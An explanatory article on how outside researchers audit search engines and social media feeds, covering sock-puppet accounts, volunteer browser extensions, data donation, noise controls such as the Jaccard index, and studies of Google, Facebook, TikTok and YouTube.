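# How outsiders audit what search engines and recommendation feeds show people

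## What is an outside audit of a search engine or a feed?

Search engines and social media feeds select the few items a person sees from billions of pages, posts and videos. An outside audit, or third-party audit, is a structured test of such a service by someone who neither runs it nor depends on the company that does. Academics, journalists, campaign groups and public authorities use these audits to answer questions such as whether a search engine favours its owner's products or a video app shows harmful material to teenagers. Companies keep their code and data private, so nearly all outside audits are output audits, which examine what the service shows people.

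The term "audit" here comes from field experiments, not accounting. According to *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014), which set out how to apply the method to internet platforms, US government economists developed the audit study in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a well-known later study, researchers sent employers made-up résumés under different names, and applicants with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than applicants with Black-sounding ones. The researchers didn't need to know how employers made their decisions, because they could change the name and count the replies.

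Metaxa, Park and colleagues applied the same logic to software in *Auditing Algorithms* (2021). They distinguished an audit from an A/B test, in which a company shows two versions of a product to different users to see how they react. An auditor studies the product rather than users' reactions, and judges the system as a whole because no single page of results can pass or fail.

### How the items get chosen

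Google describes web search in three stages. Programs called crawlers fetch pages, other software analyses them and stores them in an index, and the engine matches each query against the index and ranks the matches. According to Google's *Helping people and businesses learn how Search works*, the index holds hundreds of billions of pages, and the ranking depends on the meaning of the query, the context, and each page's relevance, quality and usability.

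Personalisation means changing results or recommendations according to what the company knows or guesses about the person. Google's *How results are automatically generated* lists location, past searches and settings as factors, and says that a search for "football" brings up the Chicago Bears in Chicago and something else in London. Google adds that its systems are not designed to infer race, religion or political affiliation, and that users can switch personalisation off. This is the company's own account, and checking such accounts is part of an auditor's job.

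A feed has no query to go on. The software behind it, a recommender system, selects and orders items that nobody specifically asked for. (The EU's 2022 law on online services, the Digital Services Act or DSA, uses the term more widely and includes the ordering of search results.) Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced how this works on X, formerly Twitter, through code that the company published in 2025. When a user opens the "For You" feed, the software first gathers some 1,700 candidate posts, partly from accounts the user follows and partly from strangers. A model then predicts, for each post, the probability of 15 kinds of reaction, such as a like, a reply or a repost. The score is a weighted sum of those probabilities, multiplied by some adjustments:

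score = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₅p₁₅) × adjustments

Here each p is a predicted probability and each w is the weight the company gives to that reaction. With the default settings in the code, a reply from a stranger keeps 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, of its score. Filters before and after this step remove posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe, and a last step mixes in advertisements. A newer release, xAI's *X algorithm* (2026), keeps the blend of followed and discovered posts but ranks everything with a model derived from the Grok language model.

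Personalisation affects almost every stage of a feed: the choice of candidates, the predictions and the filter for posts already seen. The weights appear to be the same for everybody, but they matter a great deal. Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, note that Facebook once counted an emoji reaction five times as heavily as a like. Critics blamed the change for spreading misinformation and violent content, and after the company reversed it, users received less problematic content. Meßmer and Degeling also warn against speaking of "the" algorithm. YouTube alone has at least six features that recommend content, including the homepage, the search box and autoplay. Each has its own development team and objectives, so auditors who study one may learn little about the others.

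### What the operator holds

The company has logs of who saw what and when, the trained models and the settings they run with, and the results of its own experiments on users. It can also change the system and watch what happens, which no outsider can do. Publishing code only partly closes this gap. X's 2025 release, for example, contains 30 ranking weights, all set to zero because the company supplies the real values when the system runs.

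Under European data protection law, the data controller is whoever decides why and how to process personal data. For a search engine or feed, that is usually the platform. An auditor who collects volunteers' feeds or search histories can also become a controller, with a controller's legal duties.

What remains for the outsider is black-box access, the ability to give a system inputs and see its outputs, and nothing more. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, give a compact model of the situation. Let S stand for the attributes of a user that the platform can see or infer, such as a stated age or a location. Let H stand for the history so far: every item the platform served and what the user did with it. The platform is then an unknown rule A that turns the two into a probability distribution D over all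 the items it could show next:

A(S, H) → D

The auditor never sees A or D, only the items that come out, which are draws from D.

Suppose each post shown to an account has a 20% chance of being political. An auditor can learn almost nothing about that figure from a screenshot of one post. A thousand posts would be enough to estimate it to within about 2.5 percentage points, if the posts were independent draws and the chance stayed constant. Neither condition holds in a live feed, because each post and each reaction to it joins the account's history and changes the chances for the next post. The auditor also can't rerun the same account with its age raised by 30 years, and has to create a second account with its own history instead. Black-box access to a feed is therefore much weaker than black-box access to a face recognition program, to which an auditor can submit the same photograph any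 number of times.

The model also leaves out the stock of items to choose from. The same rule will produce different feeds in Germany and Brazil just because people there post different things, so a difference in output doesn't by itself show a difference in treatment.

### Who audits, and with what access

Meßmer and Degeling use the conventional division into first-, second- and third-party audits, which is based on who does the work and who pays. In a first-party audit, or self-audit, the company's own staff examine the system. In a second-party, or commissioned, audit, the company hires an outside firm. The DSA requires very large platforms, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, to do both. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) records that the first commissioned reports came out in late 2024. In a third-party audit, the auditor has no contract with the company. Meßmer and Degeling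 include both independent research and supervision by public authorities in this category.

Auditors also differ in how much of the system they can see, and the more independent ones usually see less. Staff can read design documents and question the engineers, and a hired firm may see some of the same material. Independent auditors can mostly see only what goes into the system and what comes out, though some get more. Bekavac and Mayer had part of X's source code but no access to its engineers, trained models or live settings, and the DSA lets approved researchers request internal data. The people who can see most of the system tend to have the most reason to report that it works well.

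### Ways of collecting the evidence

Sandvig and colleagues described five audit designs in 2014. In a code audit, researchers read the program. In a noninvasive user audit, they ask users to describe or share what they saw. In a scraping audit, they run a script that sends repeated requests to the platform and stores the responses. In a sock puppet audit, they use programs that impersonate users. In a crowdsourced audit, real people, paid or volunteer, carry out the tests.

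They had little faith in the first design, reading the code, because harm tends to arise from the code and the data together, and nobody will find a line that tells the program to discriminate if the user is not white. Self-reports were unreliable because people misremember, and scraping and sock puppets risked breaking US computer crime law. They judged crowdsourcing the most promising, partly because it seemed legal to pay people to carry out the steps a program would, while writing a program that imitates a person might not be.

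Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, reviewed 62 audits and sorted them into five types that are now the usual ones. Bandy dropped the user survey from the earlier types and added the "carrier puppet."

- Code audit: researchers obtain the code and analyse it. Weber and Kosterich examined 59 open-source news apps to see how editorial choices had found their way into the software.
- Direct scrape: researchers collect data through systematic queries. A journalist at *The Atlantic* requested one Netflix address after another and found 76,897 micro-genres of film.
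- Sock puppet: programs impersonate users. Asplund and colleagues ran browsers with different simulated identities, and those imitating white users saw more housing advertisements, while those imitating African Americans saw more for predatory rent-to-own schemes.
- Carrier puppet: the test reaches real people. Lambrecht and Tucker placed a gender-neutral advertisement for science and technology careers on Facebook, and it reached fewer women than men.
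- Crowdsourced audit: real users run the test. Courtois and colleagues compared the Google results of 350 Dutch-speaking users on 27 social and political queries and found no substantial differences from personalisation.

Researchers draw the boundaries between these types of audit differently. Bandy defines crowdsourcing as hiring users, but the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021) also includes people who use browser extensions, small add-on programs, to record what they see in ordinary use. The 2014 scheme would class this as a user audit, and Sandvig and colleagues had already suggested such plug-ins because users' memories are unreliable. How people use the system matters more than the label, because the researcher controls the input when they carry out set searches but not when they browse as usual.

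### Where researchers have looked

*WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2025) provides the fullest count, reviewing 176 peer-reviewed audits of online platforms published up to the end of 2024. The acronym in its title comes from psychology and stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. The number of audits published each year grew from fewer than five before 2017 to more than 30 in both 2023 and 2024, but their attention was uneven.

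| | Most studied (number of audits) | Little studied (number of audits) |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms | Google Search 67, YouTube 31, Bing 16, Twitter 14, Facebook 13 | TikTok 5, Baidu 4, Instagram 2, LinkedIn 2 |
| Countries | United States 100, Germany 24, United Kingdom 10 | Brazil 5, Japan 3, Nigeria 2, Indonesia 1 |
| Languages | English 132, German 15, Russian 9 | Chinese 5, Spanish 5, Arabic 3, Hindi 0 |

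Urman and colleagues limited their main search to papers in English, but they also tried five other European languages and Mandarin and found no empirical audits in those languages. The limit to English therefore probably doesn't explain the skew. Besides raising a question of fairness between countries, the skew limits how widely the findings apply. A finding that a feed favours right-leaning posts in the US may not hold in a multiparty democracy, let alone under an authoritarian government, and companies' protections can be weaker elsewhere. *Empire Amplifier* (2026) points to poorer enforcement of platform rules in languages for which little data exists, and cites work showing that the Russian search engine Yandex suppresses results that label Soviet-era famines as genocides.

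The methods are also unevenly represented. Of the 176 studies, 87 scraped results without imitating any particular kind of user, 48 scraped with simulated user characteristics, and 32 used crowdsourcing. Ten, all on advertising, repurposed a platform's own functions, a method Urman and colleagues call the carrier puppet. Three were experiments that companies ran on themselves, and one examined source code. So about half of the studies show what a service gives to a more or less anonymous visitor and reveal little about personalisation.

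### What auditors ask

Many audits test for discrimination, the method's original purpose. In 2012 Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor, searched for her own name on Google and found an advertisement suggesting that she had been arrested, though she had no arrest record. She then collected the advertisements shown for more than 2,000 real names and found that they were up to 25% more likely to suggest an arrest when the name was typically Black. Metaxa and colleagues note that advertisers may have targeted Black names on purpose, or the software may have learned which wording drew more clicks. The audit could not distinguish between these explanations.

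Distortion is the most common subject, covered by 29 of Bandy's 62 studies and more than two-thirds of those in the later review for every year since 2018. The concern is that the selection misrepresents what is available, through political slant, false information or dependence on a few sources. In a 2020 audit of Apple News, Bandy and Nicholas Diakopoulos found that three outlets supplied 45% of the "Trending Stories". Whether that share is too high depends on the comparison, and there is no neutral ranking to use as the standard. In *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (2023), Cen, Mądry and Shah proposed comparing a feed with what the same user would see without filtering, such as posts from followed accounts in chronological order. This gives auditors a definite baseline, but if a user follows conspiracy theorists, the baseline will also contain many conspiracy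 theories.

Self-preferencing, where a company ranks its own products above those of rivals, has the longest history. By the mid-1970s, travel agents across the US were using SABRE, a reservation system run by American Airlines. The airline's staff noticed that agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, so the airline put its own flights first, often when they were longer and more expensive than the alternatives. Its president told Congress that favoring its own flights was the point of building the system, and in 1984 regulators required such systems to disclose their ranking criteria. In 2010 the researcher Benjamin Edelman found Google Health at the top of Google's results for every health keyword he tried. Google stopped putting it first after some publicity. A user looking for medical advice would probably not have noticed a problem, because the harm was to competitors.

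Audits of harmful content have become common since 2020, with a peak of 11 in 2023. They measure how often a service shows material such as hate speech or self-harm videos, and to whom. Newer work extends beyond ordinary posts. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), for example, audits advertising and the profiling of minors on TikTok. Auditors need a definition of harm that others will accept, and they need to count many recommendations, because a single bad one can happen for many reasons. Even a solid count can't show how the content affects people. Meßmer and Degeling note that an auditor can show that a platform spreads videos about depression, but whether the videos make anyone ill is a question for psychologists, who need different evidence.

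## What can volunteers' browsers reveal?

Only the user and the company see a personalised page, so many auditors ask users for copies. In what researchers call data donation, people knowingly give them a record of what a platform showed them or holds about them. On a computer, the usual tool is a browser extension, or plug-in, because it can read the same pages as its user, including those behind a login.

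### From consent to analysis

In *GESIS Surf*, Ramirez, Mangold and Stier (2026) describe a current extension for Chrome and Firefox that their institute, the German social science centre GESIS, has used with more than 1,000 people. The extension collects nothing until participants have given their consent, installed it and logged in with a personal username and password. It then adds a small script to every page they open, which records clicks, scrolling and the page's title, and saves the HTML, the code from which the browser draws the page. Saving the HTML is useful because researchers who kept only the address and visited it later might get a different page from the one the participant saw.

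Before sending any data, the extension checks each site against a list of rules. For a listed bank or webmail service, it keeps the name of the site but no copy of the page. For the most sensitive sites, such as pornography, it hides the name too. Participants can also pause the recording for 15 minutes at a time. The extension then sends the remaining data over an encrypted connection to a database, filed by window, tab and visit, so that researchers can reconstruct the order of events. But it records any unlisted site in full, so it could capture a small clinic's booking page unless the participant remembers to pause the recording.

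The analysis begins with a parser, a program that extracts the links, headlines or advertisements from the saved HTML. Platforms often redesign their pages, and each redesign can break the parser.

### Scheduled searches and ordinary browsing

The GESIS Surf extension records passively while people browse as usual. It captures both exposure (what a service shows a person) and engagement (what the person clicks, watches or follows). But two participants rarely type the same query at the same moment, so their results may differ only because they searched for different things.

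In the other main design, the extension does the searching. It runs the same queries at the same times in hundreds of homes and sends back the results. Since everyone asks the same question, any difference in the answers must come from the person's account, location or settings, or from chance. The researchers don't need to watch the volunteers at all, but they learn nothing about what people would have searched for themselves. (Extensions can also alter pages, as in Mozilla's YouTube experiment and studies that re-rank feeds.)

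### Sixteen searches before a German election

The best-known audit with fixed queries took place in the five weeks before Germany's federal election of September 2017. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch and researchers at the technical university in Kaiserslautern wanted to test the "filter bubble", the activist Eli Pariser's idea that personalisation surrounds people with content that matches their existing views. Every four hours, if the browser was open, a plug-in in each volunteer's browser searched Google and Google News for the names of seven parties and nine politicians, and sent the first page of results to a server. Krafft, Gamer and Zweig (2018) analysed the data in *What did you see?*.

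Volunteers installed the plug-in 4,384 times, many after reading about it on the news site Spiegel Online. The cleaned data covered 1,705 users for Google Search and 1,550 for Google News. Because of a bug, the first Firefox version gave all its users the same identification number, and the researchers had to throw away about a third of the search data.

They then compared every pair of donors who had searched for the same name at the same time. The table gives averages for some of the names, excluding the news stories Google sometimes places at the top.

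| Search term | Links in a list | Links shared by a pair | Links not shared | Not shared, without local party sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angela Merkel | 9.0 | 7.9 | 1.1 | – |
| Alexander Gauland | 9.1 | 7.2 | 1.9 | – |
| AfD | 9.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Greens | 9.2 | 6.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| Die Linke | 8.0 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| CSU | 9.0 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 3.4 |

Pairs of volunteers shared most of their links for every politician. They shared fewer for most parties, largely because Google showed people the website of their nearest party branch. The CSU was an exception that Krafft and colleagues thought worth a closer look. On Google News, pairs who searched for a politician shared 17 or 18 of 20 links.

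Some lists looked nothing like the rest, and language seemed to be the cause in most cases. A donor in France who searched for "AfD", the German far-right party, also got results for the Agence française de développement. Krafft and colleagues could produce similar lists by changing the language setting of a Google account. They concluded that the results overlapped too much for isolated filter bubbles to exist, at least for these 16 searches in those weeks.

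The unshared links are best read as an upper limit on personalisation. Google showed top news stories to some donors but not to others who searched for the same name at the same moment, and the researchers couldn't work out why. Some of this variation may have been chance, but the project had no control accounts to measure how much.

### How to subtract the noise

Two people can get different search results without any personalisation. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of a 2013 conference paper, lists the reasons. The search engine may update its index between their searches, its data centres hold slightly different copies of the index, and some users are placed in A/B tests. Google also carried over information from one search to the next. When the researchers searched from Boston for "hawaii" and then for the clothing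 chain "urban outfitters", the results included the chain's stores in Hawaii. The effect disappeared after ten minutes, so they waited 11 minutes between searches.

The main safeguard was a pair of identical accounts that sent the same query at the same moment, from neighbouring network addresses, to the same Google address. Any difference between their results had to be noise. Only a difference beyond that noise, between one of these accounts and an account that differed in some feature, could count as personalisation.

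To compare two lists, they used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of results in common by the number of different results in the two lists together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose two users get ten results each and share seven. Together they have received 13 different links, so their index is 7/13, or 0.54. Two identical control accounts, searching at the same time, share only eight of their ten results, so their index is 8/12, or 0.67. Noise alone therefore explains the drop from 1 to 0.67, and only the remaining gap of 0.13 can be attributed to personalisation. That gap amounts to a single shared link, so researchers need to average over many queries and days.

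The German averages correspond to an index of roughly 0.78 for Angela Merkel and 0.42 for Die Linke. Without control accounts, nobody can say how far below 1 two identical users would have scored.

The Jaccard index ignores the order of results, so Hannák and colleagues used Kendall's tau to compare order. Tau takes every possible pair of results, subtracts the number of pairs whose order differs between the two lists from the number whose order matches, and divides by the total number of pairs. Ten results make 45 pairs, so if two neighbouring results swap places, tau is (44 − 1)/45, or 0.96. In a pilot test, two browsers with no history scored 0.998 on the Jaccard index but only 0.88 on tau, which means Google gave them practically the same links in a different order.

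For the test with real users, the researchers paid 200 Americans with Google accounts $2 each to run 80 searches through a proxy, a server that relays web traffic. The proxy repeated every search from two fresh accounts, which served as controls. This time the researchers compared results position by position. The users' results differed from a control's 11.7 percentage points more often than the two controls' results differed from each other. For 100 Bing users, the figure was 15.8 points. Much of the personalisation on Google was based on location, such as different store branches for "home depot". Questions such as "what is gout" produced very little personalisation. The figures date from 2012 and 2013 and are now less useful than the method.

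Comparisons without matched controls can exaggerate the effect of personalisation. *You can't see what you can't see* (2019) cites an earlier test in which, on average, only 53% of results appeared in both personalised and unpersonalised searches. The unpersonalised results came through Startpage, a private search service, and Tor, a network that disguises a user's location. Switching to either can change more than the user's profile, so the test does not show that personalisation caused the other 47% of results to differ.

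### The Australian Search Experience

Australian researchers built on the German approach in 2021 with a project at ADM+S, a national research centre on automated decision-making. In its *Participant Information Sheet* (2021), ADM+S told volunteers that the plug-in would occasionally start searches by itself, and that it would ask for general details such as age and gender but nothing that could identify them. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reported that 490 people had donated 16.2 million search results since the plug-in's trial began that March. ADM+S (2021) had called for more than 3,000 participants, but only about 1,000 joined.

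From September 2021 to July 2022, the plug-in ran about 40 searches every four hours on Google Search, Google News, Google Video and YouTube (Bruns, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024, *Polarisation via Search?*). The project's totals are hard to reconcile. *The Australian Search Experience to analyse over 350 million search results* (Nickels, 2022) gives its figure in the title, whereas *Assessing Recommendation Diversity in Search Results* (Bruns, Angus and colleagues, 2025) counts nearly 42 million individual results on 4.85 million donated pages.

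The studies found little personalisation. Bruns and colleagues scored each pair of ranked lists from 0, for nothing in common, to 1, for the same results in the same order. They used cosine similarity, so their scores aren't comparable with a Jaccard index. Searches for Scott Morrison, then prime minister, averaged 0.91 in October 2021, and more than two-thirds of daily comparisons between donors averaged above 0.90. Results were personalised in a few cases, such as searches for "vaccine", which brought up nearby vaccination centres. In *Examining exposure diversity on Google News in Australia*, Meese, Obeid and colleagues (2024) tested 20 search terms and found no personalisation by demographics or geography.

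Bruns and colleagues say that research has thoroughly disproven the idea that search engines put users into individual filter bubbles. The evidence from both countries supports them for generic searches on news and politics, but the audits left out the searches most likely to reveal a problem. The researchers decided against searching for anti-vaccination content or COVID-19 conspiracy theories because the plug-in's queries could end up in a volunteer's own search history. They could therefore learn what Google returned for "vaccine" but not for "are vaccines harmful?", and the wording of a search may affect the results more than who is searching. To address this, the project's second phase, which began in 2024, uses automated personas and a much wider range of queries.

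Uniform results can also be a problem. Meese and colleagues found that a small number of websites dominated the first page of Google News. If one of those sites is unreliable, everybody sees it. Bruns and colleagues point out that Sky News Australia appeared frequently in Australian search results, although YouTube had temporarily removed its videos for COVID-19 misinformation.

### Panels for feeds

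Fixed queries don't work for a feed. To study Facebook, the US newsroom The Markup recruited a paid panel and gave its members a desktop application called Citizen Browser. Panelists signed in to Facebook once, in a separate browser that the application controlled. One to three times a day, the application loaded their homepage and the groups and pages that Facebook suggested to them, according to The Markup's *How We Built a Facebook Inspector* (2021). The accounts belonged to real people and reflected their histories, but the application captured what Facebook would show them at that moment, not what they had seen while scrolling. It also didn't record their behaviour.

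The panel began with more than 1,000 people in 48 states and later grew. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, The Markup analysed which news stories about it appeared in the Facebook feeds of more than 2,200 panelists, and found that very few reached both Trump and Biden voters. This is evidence that news on Facebook was divided, but it doesn't show whether Facebook or its users caused the division, because a feed depends partly on the friends and pages a user has chosen. The Markup acknowledged that it couldn't determine why Facebook showed any particular item.

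Digiday's *The Markup and Mozilla will track Facebook tracking its (opted-in) users* reports that Facebook changed its code in a way that made collection difficult for a while. Facebook has also demanded that another plug-in project shut down. Citizen Browser is no longer running. Waller, who worked on the project, recounts in *Citizen Browser* that it collected feeds in 2020 and 2021.

The National Internet Observatory at Northeastern University in Boston is funded by the US National Science Foundation and has no planned end date. Its browser extension has been in use since November 2022. The observatory's *For Researchers* reports about 10,000 participants in total, of whom 2,000 to 3,000 are active. The extension records which sites people visit and for how long, and saves copies of pages from services such as Google, YouTube, Amazon and ChatGPT. It ignores private browsing windows. Outside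 academics apply for access and analyse the data on the university's computers. By May 2026, the observatory's *Beyond APIs* (2026) listed search results, time spent on web pages, and conversations with ChatGPT and Gemini among the data that researchers could apply to use.

A permanent panel makes studies faster. *Building a shared infrastructure to study the internet*, a set of slides by Quintana Mathé, describes how the team repeated a study of Google Search by Robertson and colleagues in a few weeks, with about three times as many users. The original study had taken years. But roughly 21% of participants leave the panel each month. At a constant rate, only about a quarter of any group would remain after six months. Researchers who want to follow the same people through an election campaign therefore have to recruit far more than they need, at an average cost of about $50 per participant.

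### Asking the platform for the file

Europeans can also demand a record from the company. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, and to information about why it uses the data and who receives it. Article 20 gives them the right to receive the data they have provided in a machine-readable format and pass it on to someone else. This second right is narrower. It applies only to automated processing based on consent or a contract, and European regulators take "provided" to include recorded activity, such as a search history, but not what the company infers from it. Companies normally have a month to respond to either request.

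Both rights belong to the user, so an auditor needs the user's help. The participant requests the file, waits for it, downloads it and opens it in a donation tool. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) describes several of these tools. Port applies the principle that researchers should extract only the data relevant to their question. The Data Donation Module filters the file in the participant's browser and can link the result to a questionnaire. Dona, which handles messages from WhatsApp, Facebook and Instagram, replaces names with codes and shares details about the exchange but not the text.

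A volunteer's data download can include phone activity and go back to years before the audit began, but the company decides how to compile it. A viewing history lists the videos someone played and usually leaves out the ones they were offered but ignored, as well as the order in which videos appeared on the screen. Downloads are therefore better evidence of what people engaged with than of what they were shown, which is what most audits of feeds set out to measure.

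### Who volunteers

About 95% of the people The Markup approached did not join its panel, which The Markup attributed to privacy concerns, including distrust of installing an outside application. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, hoped its research platform Rally would attract hundreds of thousands or even millions of users, but a four-month pilot described in *Rally and WebScience* (2022) enrolled 2,709.

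Those who do join are unusual, and in similar ways from one project to the next:

| Share of adults | Citizen Browser panel, December 2020 | US benchmark | National Internet Observatory, 2024 | US benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school education or less | 16% | 38% | 17% | 38% |
| Hispanic | 6% | 16% | 7% | 19% |
| Aged 65 or over | 13% | 16% | 7% | 22% |

Both panels also leaned left. In The Markup's panel, 28% had voted for Donald Trump in 2020, compared with 47% of voters nationally. In the Observatory's, 15% called themselves conservative or extremely conservative, compared with 28% in a national survey.

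How much this matters depends on the question. Krafft and colleagues argued that their donors' similarity couldn't by itself explain the similar search results, because even people in different countries got nearly the same lists if Google treated them as English speakers. The argument is reasonable for fixed queries, though it rests on a few cases. It doesn't support a claim such as "the average American sees this much misinformation", because a panel with too few older and conservative users could give a badly wrong estimate.

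Researchers have tried several remedies. Paying participants attracts people who wouldn't volunteer out of curiosity, but Quintana Mathé reports that it also attracts many professional survey takers. The Australian team adjusted its data for demographic skews. Such adjustments can correct for age or education, but not for traits that nobody measured, such as willingness to let strangers record one's browsing. The Observatory's team planned to compare its panel with national surveys and commercial browsing data, and to recruit a random sample of the population. Quintana Mathé calls the random sample expensive. It is the only one of these measures that starts with people who didn't come forward by themselves, although they can still refuse to take part.

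### Phones and other people's posts

A browser extension can't record what people see in phone apps, where many of them use social media. This adds to the bias among volunteers, because a desktop panel can't include people who rely on smartphones for internet access. The Markup cites a 2019 survey in which 25% of Hispanic and 23% of Black households did so, compared with 12% of white households.

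The Observatory's Android and iPhone apps record which apps people open and for how long, along with some content. The Observatory also collects network traffic from phones. Choffnes and Cambo, in *NIO-VE*, describe summaries of that traffic, which can show that a phone exchanged data with a service but not which posts appeared on the screen. Many Android phones shut down background apps to save battery, which can interfere with collection, so the National Internet Observatory's *FAQ* has separate instructions for seven brands.

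A feed also contains posts by friends who never agreed to take part. Search audits mostly avoid this problem, which is one reason Krafft and colleagues chose Google over Facebook. The Markup dealt with it by deleting most of what it collected. Software removed names, photos, comments and friend requests before any person saw the data, and the raw files were deleted after a month. A security firm, Trail of Bits, checked the system. The Observatory keeps more data and restricts who can use it. Researchers can take away only group results based on at least 30 people. To join, participants must answer five of seven questions about the study correctly. They must understand, among other things, that nobody can guarantee their anonymity, since someone who googles their own name puts it in the data. If they leave, the Observatory keeps the data it has already collected.

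Deletion protects volunteers' friends better than access rules do, but it limits what the audit can examine. Citizen Browser could count how often Facebook showed a link to a news site, but it could not examine the comments underneath.

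## What can accounts run by researchers reveal?

Researchers control the whole history of a sock puppet, an account they run themselves, whereas they can't choose or repeat a volunteer's history. They can set the puppet's age and interests, decide what it watches, and run as many copies as they can afford. But the records show only how the platform responds to the puppet, not what real people would have chosen to watch.

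### An audit from start to finish

The TikTok audit in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, by a research institute in Bratislava, followed the usual steps, beginning with a legal question. The DSA forbids platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling to users they are reasonably certain are minors. But the law counts something as an advertisement only if the platform itself is paid to promote it, which leaves out influencers' paid endorsements. The researchers asked whether TikTok matched either kind of promotion to teenagers' interests.

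The researchers then created four pairs of TikTok accounts, each with one for a minor aged 16 or 17 and one for an adult aged 20 or 21. The accounts in a pair shared a gender, a location in Germany and a single interest: beauty, fitness, gaming or politics. The date of birth entered at registration was TikTok's only information about each user's age.

A new account has no history, so the researchers spent a day training each one. The account searched for terms such as "makeup" or "skincare", and a language model used each result's title and description to decide whether it matched the account's interest. If it did, the account watched the video to the end, liked it and saved it. Training stopped after 25 relevant videos or 51 candidates.

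Then, for ten days in December 2025, both members of each pair browsed the "For You" feed at the same time for an hour a day. They followed the rule from the training day, skipping every video that didn't match. The software saved details of every video, including the skipped ones.

A second model examined three frames from each video and labelled its topic and any advertising. It separated formal advertisements, which carry TikTok's own label, from promotions that the creator had disclosed and those that were undisclosed. Two researchers checked 113 videos by hand and agreed with the model about the type of advertisement in 90% and 89% of cases. The model did badly on the two politics accounts, whose feeds had filled up with AI-generated satire and disputes in Pakistan, so the researchers dropped them. The other six accounts were shown 7,095 videos, 1,346 of which contained some kind of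 advertising.

Finally, the researchers calculated the share of each account's advertisements that matched its interest, and subtracted the share on that topic among advertisements shown to accounts of the same age with other interests. They call the difference the profiling effect. For example, 41 of the 44 disclosed or undisclosed promotions shown to the minor interested in gaming were about gaming, compared with none of the 193 shown to the other two minors, so the profiling effect was 93 percentage points.

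| Interest | Formal ads: minor | Formal ads: adult | Other promotions: minor | Other promotions: adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | −24 points (21 ads) | +16 (6) | +86 (148) | +60 (240) |
| Fitness | no ads | +10 (301) | +84 (45) | +67 (233) |
| Gaming | +33 (7) | +14 (208) | +93 (44) | +87 (93) |

The minors saw 28 formal advertisements in total and the adults saw 515. The researchers conclude that TikTok complied with the ban. The low total is better evidence for this than the profiling effects are, since 28 advertisements are too few to show whether TikTok tailored them. However, the minor interested in beauty saw more formal advertisements than her adult partner.

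The other promotions closely matched the minors' interests, which is partly to be expected, since a feed that shows gaming videos to a gamer will also show the promotions that gaming creators make. The audit therefore shows that ordinary recommendation delivers commercial content to receptive teenagers, which is enough for the researchers' argument that the legal definition is too narrow. It doesn't show that TikTok singles out teenagers for advertising.

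With only one account in each position, the audit also can't separate the effect of age from chance variation in a single feed. Search audits deal with this by running duplicates, such as the paired control accounts used by Hannák and colleagues. *Scaling up Search Engine Audits* (Ulloa, Makhortykh and Urman, 2021) describes a larger version, in which hundreds of automated browsers queried eight search engines. The browsers saved the actual result pages because search engines' APIs sometimes return different results.

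### A hundred thousand viewers on YouTube

*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) was the largest of the earlier audits. It trained 100,000 sock puppets, many of them duplicates, to test whether YouTube recommends videos that match partisan viewers' politics and then leads them towards extremes. The puppets didn't sign in to Google accounts, so YouTube recognised them by cookies, small files that websites store in a browser.

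The researchers first needed a political position for each video. They looked up who had shared it on Twitter and counted how many well-known figures of the left (L) and right (R) those people followed:

slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

If the people sharing a video followed 30 figures on the right and 10 on the left, the video's slant was (30 − 10)/40, or +0.5. Videos below −0.6 counted as very left and those at +0.6 or above as very right, with three bands in between. Each puppet watched 100 random videos from one band, for 30 seconds each. It then opened the homepage and followed the "up next" recommendations for 20 steps.

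The homepage clearly reflected the training. The top recommendation was very left for 58.0% of the very-left puppets and very right for 65.5% of the very-right ones. Among the first eight recommendations, the figures fell to 33.6% and 48.0%. Very-left puppets also got some right-leaning videos, more often than very-right puppets got left-leaning ones.

Following the recommendations barely changed how extreme the videos were. The average slant went from −0.75 to −0.79 for very-left puppets and from +0.77 to +0.79 for very-right ones. However, these averages covered only videos within each puppet's own band, so they couldn't have moved far.

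Haroon and colleagues also checked the recommendations against lists of 4,150 channels that earlier researchers had classed as problematic, including QAnon, white-identity and socialist channels. These channels accounted for 1.2% of recommendations at the first step and 2.5% at the peak, yet 36.1% of puppets encountered at least one. A low rate can affect many viewers because each viewer gets many recommendations. If every recommendation had an independent 1% chance of being problematic, a viewer who received 40 would have a 33% chance of seeing at least one problematic recommendation.

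Unlike real viewers, the puppets always accepted the next video. Later researchers tried to allow for viewers' choices with "counterfactual bots" that start from real people's viewing histories. How the accounts are trained may also affect the results. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) lists viewing time among the possible reasons its findings differed from those of earlier audits. The YouTube results describe the platform as it used to be, and similar studies have become harder to do. According to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), sock-puppet studies multiplied on YouTube mainly because its API supplied data that it no longer offers.

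### Does browsing elsewhere change YouTube?

Because their puppets were not signed in, Haroon and colleagues assumed that only viewing history affected the recommendations. But Google also collects data about visitors to other companies' websites, through its analytics service and embedded YouTube videos, and its privacy policy allows it to use this data to personalise recommendations.

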